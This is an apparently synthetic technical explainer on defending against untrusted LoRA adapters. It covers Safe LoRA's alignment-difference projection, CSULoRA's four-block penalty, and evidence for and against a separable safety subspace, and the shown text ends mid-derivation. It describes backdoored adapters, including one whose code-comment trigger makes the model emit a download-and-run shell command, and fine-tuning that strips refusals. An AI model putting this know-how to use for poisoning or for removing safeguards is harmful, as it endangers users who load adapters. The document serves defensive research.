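# Sanitizing Untrusted LoRA Adapters Before Use by Projection and Pruning

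## What does it mean to sanitize an adapter before loading it?

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small file of weight changes that gives a large language model a new skill or style without altering the model's own weights. Anyone can train one and publish it on a model hub such as Hugging Face, and anyone else can download it and attach it to their own copy of the model. Sanitizing an adapter means rewriting its weights before attaching it, to remove any harmful behavior it adds while keeping as much of its skill as possible. Projection does this by keeping only the part of a weight change that lies inside (or outside) a chosen set of directions, while pruning deletes some of the pieces that make up the change.

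### How a LoRA adapter changes a layer

A language model consists largely of layers that multiply a vector of numbers by a matrix of weights. If x is the vector entering a layer and W the layer's weight matrix, the output is Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of a task, adjusts every entry of W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, kept W frozen instead and trained a separate correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

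```
output = Wx + ΔW x,   where   ΔW = (α/r) · B A
```

The matrix A has r rows and reduces the input to r numbers. B has r columns and expands those numbers to the size of the output. r is the rank of the adapter, and ΔW is its update to that layer. The constant α sets the strength of the update, which is divided by r so the trainer doesn't have to retune other settings when the rank changes. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the update is zero at first and the model starts out identical to the base model.

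B and A together hold far fewer numbers than W. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical width and uses rank 8. At that width, a square W holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, while B and A together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. On GPT-3, whose layers are 12,288 wide, Hu and colleagues adapted two of the attention matrices in each layer at rank 4 and cut the saved checkpoint from 350GB to 35MB.

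A user can also merge the adapter by computing W + ΔW once and storing the result as the new weight. A merged model runs as fast as the original, and subtracting ΔW undoes the merge. Sanitizing happens before merging, while B and A are still in a separate file and the user can inspect everything the stranger contributed.

### A trusted base and an untrusted file

The usual threat model assumes that the defender trusts the base model but not the adapter, which matches how the files are distributed. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun et al., 2025) points out that base models come from a few established organizations, whereas adapters are typically created and shared by individual developers and aren't certified by anyone. Public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of community adapters, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*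 (2026), and users often deploy them after only a quick check.

The defender can read every number in B and A but rarely knows which examples produced them. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, about 89% of adapters either lacked a released training set or relied directly on public datasets. Because that figure combines the two cases, it does not show how many adapters have no training data for a defender to inspect. The defender can't rely on a published dataset either, since a dishonest author can publish one dataset and train on another.

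Studies differ in what else they assume the defender has. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) assumes the defender has 12 clean instructions and no budget for full retraining, and it varies the defender's knowledge of the trigger from complete to none. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) allows a little data from the adapter's task and some generic harmful prompts, but no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses no prompts. It projects the adapter onto directions taken from the model's own safety training, so it needs the model's weights from before and after that training.

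### Lost refusals and hidden triggers

An adapter can do harm in two ways, and they call for different defenses.

One kind of damage is a general loss of refusals. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and further training can weaken this behavior. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with a rank-8 adapter on 100 harmful examples, and the share of harmful prompts that the model failed to refuse rose from 3.03% to 95.76%. Testers can detect this damage by asking a few dozen harmful questions, without knowing a secret phrase.

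An honest author may cause the same damage by accident, though the evidence on how often is mixed. In the same study, training on some 50,000 ordinary instructions raised the failure rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat to 86.67% but changed that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by only about three points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that refusals weakened in two models after training on school mathematics, though less than after training on harmful data. But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the refusal rate of a three-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 82% to 95% after benign LoRA training. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four models on harmless tasks and found that safety generally fell in the first two passes through the data and then recovered. Only the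 smallest model showed an average increase in harmful answers.

Part of this disagreement comes from how safety was measured. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions, some of the models answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of those answers as unsafe.

The other harm is a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, so a buyer who tests the adapter on its advertised task will see nothing wrong. Fu and Gao built one by training an adapter on 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 that ended in a particular code comment. The target answer to those 50 was a command that downloads a script from the internet and runs it. The adapted model produced the command on all 12 new prompts with the comment attached. In another of their adapters, with three triggers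 and three different commands, the backdoor activated on 94.4% of triggered prompts and none of 12 clean ones.

The two harms can overlap, since the backdoors that Huo and colleagues study switch off refusals when the trigger appears. Still, the defenses rely on different evidence. To restore refusals in general, a defender needs some idea of what safe behavior looks like in the weights, which the model's own safety training can provide. That may be of little help against a backdoor that prints a shell command, since the command need not involve any refusal. For backdoors, defenders look instead at how the adapter's output shifts when a phrase is added to the prompt. An adapter that has stopped refusing shows no such shift, because it misbehaves with or without the phrase.

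### Singular directions and projection

Both kinds of defense rest on two operations from linear algebra, and a layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show them. Take this update:

```
ΔW = [ 6  −4 ]
     [ 8   3 ]
```

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of pieces, each of the form σuvᵀ. Here v is a direction of length one among the inputs, u is a direction of length one among the outputs, and the singular value σ is a strength. The layer measures how much of v the input contains, multiplies that amount by σ, and sends the result out along u. All the v's are perpendicular to each other, and so are all the u's. Each such pair is a singular direction of the update. For the matrix above there are two:

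```
σ₁ = 10,  u₁ = ( 0.6, 0.8),  v₁ = (1, 0)
σ₂ =  5,  u₂ = (−0.8, 0.6),  v₂ = (0, 1)

ΔW = [ 6  0 ]  +  [ 0  −4 ]
     [ 8  0 ]     [ 0   3 ]
```

The squared entries of ΔW add up to 125, of which the first piece holds 100 and the second 25. Researchers call these sums energy, so the stronger direction carries 80% of the update's energy. If the defender wants to keep only one piece, the stronger is the best choice because, by the Eckart–Young theorem, no other matrix of rank one is closer to ΔW. The squared error is 25, the energy of the discarded piece. A defender who suspects the strongest direction cuts it instead and keeps the matrix on the right. An update of rank 8 has at most eight singular directions with non-zero strength, however wide the layer is.

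Singular directions are easy to confuse with rank components. A rank component is one column of B multiplied by the matching row of A, so it depends on how the author happened to factor the update. The same ΔW could arrive in this form, with a scaling factor of 1:

```
B = [  2  −4 ]     A = [  1  0 ]
    [ 11   3 ]         [ −1  1 ]
```

Deleting the first rank component (the first column of B and the first row of A) leaves a matrix with rows (4, −4) and (−3, 3), which resembles neither singular piece. This matters for security because whoever uploads the file chooses the factors. The singular directions depend only on the product BA, so refactoring does not change them.

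Orthogonal projection takes a direction as given and divides a matrix into the part along it and the part perpendicular to it. For an output direction u of length one, the projector is P = uuᵀ. Multiplying by P keeps what lies along u, and multiplying by I − P, where I is the identity matrix, removes it. With u = (1, 0), the first output:

```
P ΔW = [ 6  −4 ]     (I − P) ΔW = [ 0  0 ]
       [ 0   0 ]                  [ 8  3 ]
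```

The projector onto several perpendicular directions is P = UUᵀ, where the columns of U are those directions. A projector multiplied on the left of ΔW acts on the layer's outputs, and one multiplied on the right acts on its inputs.

If we had picked u = (0.6, 0.8), the removal would have left the matrix with rows (0, −4) and (0, 3), which is also what removing the strongest singular direction leaves. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and defenses differ mostly in where the direction comes from. Hsu and colleagues derive theirs from the change that safety training made to the model, while Fu and Gao's trigger-difference projection uses the main direction in which the adapter's output moves when a phrase is added to the prompt.

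After the edit, the defender wants a normal adapter file again. If the projection acts only on outputs, this takes no extra work, because (I − P)BA is already the product of an edited B and the old A. Other corrections can raise the rank, so *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) finishes with an SVD, keeps the r strongest directions, and puts the square root of each singular value into each of the new factors B and A. This keeps the file in its original shape but discards the rest of the corrected update.

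### Editing, judging and steering

Sanitizing is one of several ways to handle an untrusted adapter. Another is to classify it as poisoned or benign. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) computes five statistics from the adapter's update to each of four attention matrices and feeds the resulting 20 numbers to a simple classifier. Without running the language model, the classifier made no errors on held-out adapters for three model families. But a classifier can only accept or reject an adapter, and a user who rejects one loses its useful skill along with the backdoor.

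Other defenses work while the model is running. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the r numbers between A and B at a small subset of the adapted matrices, 5% by default, and rejects any prompt that produces a concentrated spike there. Huo and colleagues instead add a fixed vector to the model's internal state at each of the last eight layers, which pushes it back toward the base model's way of refusing. Neither method changes the adapter, so the protection lasts only while the monitor or steering code is attached, and anyone who copies the adapter file also copies the backdoor. Users can merge or share a sanitized adapter without any companion software.

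(The name LoRA-Patch now covers two things. Huo and colleagues describe steering with unchanged weights, while the "LoRA-Patch" that Fu and Gao test as a rival is a formula that edits B. Results for the edited version do not automatically carry over to the steering method.)

### Two measures, and the empty adapter as a baseline

The standard measure of harm is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wants. Each study defines its own test. Hsu and colleagues count a success whenever the answer to a harmful prompt contains no phrase from a list of refusals. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also search for refusal patterns, but on a different set of prompts. Refusal matching is crude because it would count a stray letter in reply to a harmful request as a successful attack. Fu and Gao test whether a trigger produces the planted payload,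 and the choice of prompts alone changed their results substantially. The same poisoned adapter scored 100% on 12 prompts with its exact training trigger, 60.4% when they attached 20 varied suffixes to those prompts, and 70.3% with 20 suffixes on 50 fresh instructions. ASR figures from different papers are therefore not comparable, and even within a paper, one prompt in a 12-prompt test changes the ASR by more than eight points.

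For skill, the useful measure is the share of gain kept:

```
share of gain kept = (sanitized score − base score) / (original adapter score − base score)
```

Subtracting the base model's score matters because that model can usually do part of the task already. In the dialogue-summary test of Hsu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 34% without an adapter, 50.66% with one whose training data included 100 harmful examples, and 49.79% after sanitizing, which preserved about 95% of the gain. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to follow detailed formatting instructions, with unsafe examples making up 5% of the data. The base model scored 73.57, the original adapter 82.96, and the corrected adapter 79.20. The correction preserved only 60% of the gain, although it lowered the adapter's score by less than 5%.

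The measure is meaningless if training the adapter taught the model nothing. It can also exceed 100% if sanitizing improves the score, or fall below zero.

The simplest defense is to discard the adapter, which takes no computation and removes every harm the adapter could bring, along with all of its skill. Fu and Gao confirmed that this removes the harm by setting B to zero in their poisoned adapters, after which ASR fell to 0% on every model. They also note that projecting out all r output directions of an adapter has the same effect, since nothing of B survives. Discarding is therefore the extreme setting of a projection method, and the method is useful only if it can control the harm without going that far.

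The comparison on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues shows that this is a real hurdle. One of the rivals they tested, RESTA, adds a "safety vector" to the weights of the fine-tuned model:

| What the user loads | Task score | ASR | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original adapter | 82.96 | 60.58% | 100% |
| No adapter | 73.57 | 2.69% | 0% |
| Adapter after CSULoRA | 79.20 | 1.73% | 60% |
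| Adapter after RESTA | 66.47 | 5.19% | −76% |

RESTA lowers ASR by 55 points relative to the original adapter, but it still does worse than an empty adapter on both ASR and task performance. CSULoRA passes this comparison because it keeps over half of the task gain at an ASR close to the base model's. Its one-point advantage over the base model comes from a single training seed, so it is weak evidence.

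In one test, sanitizing a purely harmful adapter worked no better than deleting it. Hsu and colleagues sanitized the Llama-2 adapter trained only on the 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate (ASR) returned to 3.03% and the general quality score to 6.34, compared with 3.03% and 6.31 for the model with no adapter.

Tests of general ability can miss the same problem. Fu and Gao report that a purified model answered 38.3% of 300 multiple-choice questions correctly, against 38.7% for the base model, and reasonably conclude that there was no detectable damage to general reasoning. But discarding the adapter would have restored the base model's 38.7%, so this result doesn't show whether any of the adapter's own skill survived.

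## How does Safe LoRA project an adapter onto a safety-aligned subspace?

Developers usually train a base model to continue text, then train it further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Safe LoRA (Hsu et al.) subtracts the weights before this second stage from the weights after it, and uses the difference to decide which parts of an untrusted adapter to keep.

### The procedure

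The defender handles each adapted weight matrix separately. For one matrix, the procedure is:

```
V = W_aligned − W_unaligned                        (alignment difference)
Ĉ = V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ                                   (projector)
similarity = ⟨ΔW, ĈΔW⟩ / ( ‖ΔW‖ · ‖ĈΔW‖ )
if similarity < τ, replace ΔW with ĈΔW
```

For Llama-2-7B, W_aligned comes from the chat model and W_unaligned from the base model. Their difference V reflects both safety and conversational ability, since the same training taught the model both. The columns of V span a set of output directions called the safety-aligned subspace, and Ĉ is meant to keep only the part of an update that lies in this subspace.

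The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the update and its projected version. The numerator is the sum of the products of the two matrices' matching entries, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of a matrix's energy. A value of 1 means the projection did not change the update's direction. For a genuine projector, the similarity also equals the square root of the share of the update's energy inside the subspace. Hsu and colleagues used a threshold τ of 0.35 in one test, which would select updates with less than about 12% of their energy in the subspace.

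Hsu and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning damages safety where the adapter's update departs from the alignment difference. They therefore replace the updates with low similarity and keep the rest to protect the adapter's skill. Instead of setting a threshold, a defender can choose a number K and replace the K updates with the lowest similarity.

Since Ĉ acts only on the layer's outputs, the defender applies it to B and leaves A as it was. (Readers of the original paper should note that it writes the update as ABᵀ, so its A is the matrix that most LoRA software calls B.)

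### The exact formula and its fast substitute

The formula for Ĉ is the textbook projector onto the columns of a matrix, and it works as intended when V has more rows than columns and no column is a combination of the others. But the attention matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2-7B are square. If a square V has an inverse, the formula collapses:

```
V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ  =  V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ  =  I
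```

If V is invertible, its columns span every possible output, so no part of an update lies outside the subspace. Every update then has a similarity of 1, and no threshold below 1 selects any of them. If V is not invertible, neither is VᵀV, and the defender cannot compute the formula as written. To remove part of an update, the defender would have to make a further choice, such as keeping only the strongest singular directions of V.

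In practice, Safe LoRA uses a different matrix, which Hsu and colleagues introduce as a faster approximation:

```
C = V Vᵀ / ‖V‖
```

It took 0.0086 seconds to compute on their hardware, against 2.17 seconds for the exact version. A small example shows how far apart the two are. Take V = diag(2, 1), the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

```
Exact:       VᵀV = diag(4, 1),   (VᵀV)⁻¹ = diag(0.25, 1)
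             Ĉ = diag(2·0.25·2, 1·1·1) = diag(1, 1)

Substitute:  VVᵀ = diag(4, 1),   ‖V‖ = √(4 + 1) ≈ 2.236
             C ≈ diag(1.79, 0.45)
```

The exact projector leaves every update unchanged. The substitute, C, increases the update's contribution to the first output by 79% and cuts its contribution to the second by more than half. Applying a projector twice gives the same result as applying it once, but applying C twice multiplies these contributions by 3.2 and 0.2, so C is not a projection.

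The rationale that Hsu and colleagues give for the method describes yet another operation. They treat V as a single vector in the space of all matrices, and projecting an update onto one vector would leave only a multiple of V. Applied to the two-by-two update used earlier to illustrate singular directions, the three operations give:

```
Original update:              [ 6.0  −4.0 ]
                              [ 8.0   3.0 ]

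Exact projector Ĉ:            [ 6.0  −4.0 ]
                              [ 8.0   3.0 ]

Projection onto V itself:     [ 6.0   0.0 ]
                              [ 0.0   3.0 ]

Substitute C:                 [10.7  −7.2 ]
                              [ 3.6   1.3 ]
```

The substitute raises the energy of the update from 125 to 181, which no orthogonal projection can do. The similarity is 0.84, so a threshold of 0.35 would have left this update unchanged.

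The size of V matters too. If every entry were a hundred times smaller, so that V = diag(0.02, 0.01), the similarity would still be 0.84, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on overall scale. But C would also be a hundred times smaller, and multiplying by it would reduce the update to about 1% of its former strength. In general, C multiplies the part of an update along the i-th output direction of V by σᵢ²/‖V‖, where σᵢ is the matching singular value of V. This factor is never larger than σᵢ, so if the largest singular value of V is below 1, C shrinks every update it multiplies. Dividing by ‖V‖² instead of ‖V‖ would remove this dependence on scale, but the result would still be a weighting of directions, not a projection.

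### Why the method may work

This arithmetic suggests a simpler explanation for Safe LoRA's results than the geometric one. Where C is small, the projected update is close to zero, so the layer's weights are nearly those of the safety-trained model. The model refuses again because the adapter has lost most of its influence on those layers, whether or not what remains of the update points in a safe direction.

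Some of the published scores fit this account. As noted earlier, replacing every update of a purely harmful Llama-2 adapter gave the same attack success rate as loading no adapter. Hsu and colleagues got the same result when they fine-tuned all the model's weights on the harmful examples and multiplied the whole weight change by C. The attack success rate fell from 95.45% to 3.03%, the same as the untouched chat model's. The score on MT-Bench, which rates general answer quality from 1 to 10, rose from 4.33 to 6.40, close to the untouched model's 6.31.

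Hsu and colleagues also tried the exact formula on the purely harmful adapter and report a harmfulness score of 1.18, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5. This result is harder to explain, because the matrix they computed cannot have been the identity, which would have left the score at 4.66. Perhaps V had no proper inverse, or rounding errors were large. Forming VᵀV squares the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values, which can make the inverse very inaccurate. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

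To help separate the two explanations, the defender could run a control that sets the selected updates to zero instead of multiplying them by C, then measure refusals and skill again. If the scores matched, V would matter only for choosing which matrices to edit. The paper's ablations vary the number of edited matrices but do not include this control. Users of Safe LoRA can at least compare the norm of each update before and after the edit to see whether C has rotated the update or only shrunk it.

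Another weakness of the similarity test is that it ignores sign. An update equal to −V would undo the alignment training completely, yet it lies in the column space of V. A genuine projector would leave it unchanged, giving a similarity of 1. With the substitute and V = diag(2, 1), the similarity is 0.94, so the update still passes easily. A rank-8 adapter could not normally reproduce all of −V, but it could copy the eight strongest directions. Low similarity therefore shows that an update differs from the alignment difference, not that it is harmful. Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may find a way around it.

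### What the original experiments measured

The experiments used rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of each attention layer. In the most realistic test, Hsu and colleagues trained adapters to summarize dialogues, using 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 harmful ones:

| Model | ASR, no adapter | ASR, original adapter | ASR after Safe LoRA | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.03% | 45.45% | 8.79% | 95% |
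| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.36% | 20.61% | 10.30% | 98% |
| Gemma | 2.12% | 93.33% | 32.42% | 80% |

Safe LoRA kept most of the summarizing skill on all three models. It restored refusals nearly to their original level on the two Llama models, but on Gemma almost a third of harmful requests still succeeded.

Safe LoRA also helped when the training data contained no deliberately harmful examples. On the Llama-2 adapter trained on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, it lowered the attack success rate from 86.67% to 6.67% and raised the MT-Bench score from 5.06 to 5.62. A separate comparison of the exact and fast formulas gives an MT-Bench score of 6.35 for the fast version on the same data, close to that of the model with no adapter. A difference in the number of edited matrices might explain the higher score. On Llama-3, a harmless summarizing adapter kept 93% of its gain after sanitizing,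 and the attack success rate fell only slightly, from 7.27% to 6.97%.

The other two defenses in these tests change the training data. SafeInstr adds examples of safe answers, and Backdoor Enhanced Alignment adds safety examples containing a secret phrase, which the defender later adds to prompts to trigger refusals. Both left Gemma more vulnerable than Safe LoRA did, with attack success rates of 90.61% and 50%, respectively. Neither helps someone who downloads a finished adapter, because that person doesn't control the training.

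Hsu and colleagues tested only attacks in which fine-tuning causes a general loss of refusals. They did not test hidden triggers, despite the name of that rival method, so their results don't show whether Safe LoRA can remove a backdoor.

It is also unclear how a user should set the threshold. In the Llama-2 summary test, a threshold of 0.35 selected 7 of the 64 adapted matrices, or about 11%. On Llama-3, the researchers edited about 35%. When they raised the harmful share of the Llama-2 data to 30% and 50%, they edited 18 and 34 matrices, which lowered the attack success rate to 8.79% and 10.30%. For the purely harmful adapter, they edited all of them. Editing more matrices generally reduced the model's skill more. The researchers do not say whether one fixed threshold produced all these counts, and a user who downloads an adapter cannot know what share of its training data was harmful.

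Hsu and colleagues justify editing every matrix of the harmful adapter with another measure, the sum of 1/(1 + d) over all adapted matrices, where d is the size of the difference between an update and its projected version. The Alpaca adapter scored 0.80, the summarizing adapter 0.73 and the harmful adapter 0.45. These scores are probably averages, although the formula is a sum. If 64 terms added up to 0.80, a typical d would be about 79, which is very large for an adapter's update. An average of 0.80 requires a d of only about 0.25.

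The damage also varied between runs. The paper's main results give an attack success rate of 45.45% for Llama-2 after training on the dialogue mixture, but an appendix gives 18.18% for what appears to be the same mixture. With the sanitized adapter, the rates were 8.79% and 12%, respectively. Differences of a few points between defenses in these experiments are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

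### The case for a safety subspace

Safe LoRA is based on the assumption that safe behavior occupies identifiable directions in the weights, separate from those for other skills. Later research has produced evidence for and against this.

Some of the supporting evidence comes from gradients, the weight changes that a training step would make. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, computed separate gradients for refusing harmful requests, solving math problems and writing database queries. They then applied singular value decomposition and measured how much of each gradient's energy lay in its ten strongest directions:

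| Model | Refusals | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 45% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 88% | 48% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90% | 32% | 40% |

A few directions account for most of the change that would make the model better at refusing, while math and code draw on many more. A single refusal example recovered most of the refusal directions. Its subspace had an overlap above 0.8 with that of a full batch, where 1 means identical. Zhang and colleagues also found that the refusal gradient usually pointed against the math and code gradients, which would explain why training on harmless data can weaken refusals.

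A training method based on this idea checks at each step whether the task gradient opposes the refusal gradient. If it does, the method projects out the part of the task gradient that lies in the strongest refusal directions. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on a mixture of math and harmful examples, the attack success rate was 97.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 0% with the projection. The math score rose from 76.7% to 84.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 84.7% with the projection, which therefore kept about 98% of the gain. Removing ten directions was enough to stop almost all unsafe answers, while removing 100 or more noticeably lowered the math score.

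This is good evidence that safety depends heavily on a few directions, but it doesn't validate Safe LoRA. Zhang and colleagues protect the safety directions by keeping new training out of them, whereas Safe LoRA keeps only the part of an update that lies inside its safety-aligned subspace. Their gradient method also works only during training, when the defender can recompute the refusal directions at every step. Finally, the refusal gradient might be concentrated in a few directions simply because refusals tend to resemble each other much more than solutions to math problems do.

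*LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence from finished models. The method, low-rank safety subspace fusion, repairs a fine-tuned model by adding a correction to its weights. To build the correction, the defender fine-tunes the safe chat model on 500 harmful questions and answers to produce an unsafe copy, then subtracts the copy's weights from the safe model's. This gives a safety vector, which plays much the same role as V.

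The defender then filters this vector. Zhou and colleagues run 128 harmful questions with refusals through the safe model, record the outputs of each layer, normalize them and take their singular value decomposition. If pᵢ is the share of energy in the i-th direction, the number r of directions to keep comes from an entropy score:

```
H_r = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_r log p_r)
keep enough directions that  H_r / H_n > η
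```

Here H_n is the score for all n directions and η is a chosen threshold. The value of r can differ between layers because a layer whose energy is spread widely needs more directions to reach the threshold. The defender forms a projector from the kept directions, applies it to the safety vector, and adds the result to the fine-tuned model. In the final version, Zhou and colleagues also give extra weight to the strongest directions, so their matrix is no longer strictly a projector, like the fast substitute in Safe LoRA.

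They tested LSSF on LoRA adapters trained to classify text. On a news task, Llama-3.1-8B with the adapter was 86% accurate but refused only 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. After LSSF, accuracy was 85% and the model refused every request. RESTA, a competing method that adds the safety vector unfiltered, gave 69% accuracy and 51% refusals. On a harder task of sorting questions by topic, RESTA reduced accuracy from 63% to 25%, while accuracy after LSSF was 64%.

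The comparison suggests that part of the safety vector is enough to restore refusals, and that the discarded part causes much of the damage to other skills. Filtering helped less on Qwen2.5-7B, where the unfiltered vector did almost as well on the news task, with the same 92% accuracy and 99% refusals on AdvBench. More importantly, LSSF adds a safe correction without removing anything from the adapter. Its success does not show that the chosen directions affect only safety, or that harmful changes lie outside them.

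### The case against

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the premise more directly in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. For each of five Llama and Qwen models, with about one billion to seven billion parameters, they subtracted the base weights from the aligned weights, as Safe LoRA does, and ranked the singular directions of the difference by strength. They then fine-tuned copies of the aligned model on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful exchanges, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay in the strongest alignment directions.

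If those directions were specific to safety, the harmful and useful changes should have behaved differently. In terms of energy they did not. The share of energy kept grew in proportion to the number of directions, at the same rate for both kinds of training and for random directions. The effects on behavior were uneven, though. These are the results for Llama-2-7B when Ponkshe and colleagues kept half of the directions:

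| Part of the weight change kept | Math accuracy after math training | Harmfulness (1–5) after harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 0.20 | 1.74 |
| Half, strongest alignment directions | 0.26 | 2.61 |
| Half, alignment directions chosen at random | 0.25 | 2.09 |
| Half, directions from a random matrix | 0.25 | 2.15 |
| All | 0.30 | 3.41 |

Keeping the strongest alignment directions preserved more of the math skill than keeping random ones, but it also preserved more of the harm. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that training of any kind, useful or harmful, has a large effect in these directions. On Llama-2, however, the difference was much larger for harm. Keeping the strongest directions preserved 52% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 21% to 25% for random ones, while math accuracy differed by only one point. The alignment difference may therefore contain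 some information about safety in this model, but the result is the opposite of what Safe LoRA relies on, because an update confined to the safety-aligned subspace was more harmful than one confined to a random subspace of the same size.

The opposite operation did not separate harm from skill either. Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture of math problems and 20% harmful examples, and removed the part of the weight change along the strongest alignment directions. Harmfulness and math accuracy fell together. Removing the alignment directions hurt math more than removing random ones did, with no clear extra benefit for safety. (The detailed figures for this test are hard to use, because the paper labels them as results of keeping the directions, and they rise with the number of directions as they would in that case.)

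These tests don't rule out a safety subspace outside the alignment difference. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different weight changes. Alignment training and harmful training affect safety in opposite ways, so if safety had its own region of the weights, both should act on it and their directions should overlap strongly. In every layer of all five models, some other pair of changes overlapped more than these two did. In the combined results, the largest overlap was between the harmful and math changes. The findings also held for a model they had trained for safety with a different technique, direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

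The two sides of this dispute can both be right. Zhang and colleagues show that safety is concentrated, in that a few directions strongly influence refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues show that it is not separate, since ordinary learning relies on the same powerful directions. A defender who controls training can benefit from concentration alone, by avoiding a small number of directions at each training step. Sanitizing a finished adapter by projection also requires separation, because a single projection has to remove the harmful part of the update while keeping the useful part.

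The negative evidence is more relevant to Safe LoRA because it concerns the subspace that the method uses, but it does not test the method directly. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead of training LoRA adapters, and they used true projectors on a chosen number of directions, whereas Safe LoRA rescales selected matrices with C. They also considered only linear subspaces. Their results undermine Hsu and colleagues' explanation for the method but do not contradict the measured drop in attack success, since shrinking a few harmful updates would produce that drop even if no safety subspace existed. Researchers have not abandoned the idea of a safety subspace, and the method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* still begins by dividing a model's weights into safety-relevant and safety-irrelevant parts.

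### The need for two checkpoints

Safe LoRA requires both checkpoints, but the storage is manageable. For the 64 matrices in the Llama-2 experiments, V contains about 1.07 billion numbers, which take up roughly 2.1GB at two bytes each. The defender can keep V on disk and load one matrix at a time.

The greater obstacle is that the base model may not be available. Hsu and colleagues note that most open models come in both base and chat versions, but some developers release only the chat version. The defender can then fine-tune the chat model on harmful examples and use the result as the unaligned model, much as Zhou and colleagues do. This makes Safe LoRA less convenient, because the defender needs harmful data and computing time for training, and ends up with an unsafe model to manage.

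Hsu and colleagues found that this stand-in worked about as well as the official base model. They sanitized a purely harmful Llama-2 adapter with each version of V, and the harmfulness scores were very close in all 11 categories of request. They take this as a sign that either version can supply the alignment matrix. Yet the two matrices should differ considerably, because the one made with the base model includes everything the model learned in becoming a chatbot, while the one made with the stand-in includes only what a little harmful training changed. If C mainly shrinks the updates, both matrices would produce low harmfulness scores on a purely harmful adapter regardless of their directions. A test on an adapter with a useful skill would be more informative, since the choice of V could then affect how much of that skill survives.

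## Can a softer correction restore refusals and keep more skill?

For each weight matrix, Safe LoRA either leaves the adapter's update unchanged or multiplies the whole update by C. CSULoRA (closest safe update low-rank adaptation), by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, instead edits every update. It splits each one into four parts according to their overlap with the alignment difference V, keeps one part unchanged and shrinks the other three. Like Safe LoRA, it needs the model's weights from before and after safety training, but no prompts or further training.

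### Splitting an update into four blocks

CSULoRA uses only the strongest singular directions of V, enough to hold 95% of V's energy, to avoid a projector that removes nothing. Their output sides give the projector P_out, and their input sides give P_in. Both are true projectors, so unlike Safe LoRA's C, they do not depend on V's magnitude.

Applying the projectors on both sides of an update divides it into four blocks:

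```
ΔW₁ = P_out ΔW P_in                 input and output inside the subspace
ΔW₂ = P_out ΔW (I − P_in)           only the output inside
ΔW₃ = (I − P_out) ΔW P_in           only the input inside
ΔW₄ = (I − P_out) ΔW (I − P_in)     neither inside
```

The blocks add up to ΔW and are perpendicular to each other, so their energies E₁ to E₄ add up to the energy of ΔW. CSULoRA treats ΔW₁ as safe because that block connects inputs and outputs that alignment training changed strongly. This extends Safe LoRA's assumption about outputs to inputs as well, and the evidence that safety has no separate subspace counts against it just as much. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that their subspace may be noisy, incomplete or entangled with other things the model learned.

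### How much to shrink each block

The method looks for a new update X that stays close to the original but has less energy in the last three blocks. It minimizes:

```
½ ‖X − ΔW‖²  +  ½ ( λ₂‖X₂‖² + λ₃‖X₃‖² + λ₄‖X₄‖² )
```

The first term is the cost of departing from the original update, and the λ's set the price of keeping energy in each penalized block. A λ of zero leaves its block alone, and a very large λ removes the block almost completely, as a hard projection would. Because the blocks are perpendicular, we can solve for each one separately. The derivative for block b is zero when:

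```
X_b − ΔW_b + λ_b X_b = 0,   so   X_b = γ_b ΔW_b   with   γ_b = 1 / (1 + λ_b)
```

The first block has no penalty and stays as it was. For the others, CSULoRA computes the penalties from the update itself:

```
E_ref = E₁ + β (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄),   β = 0.05
λ_b   = E_b / E_ref
```

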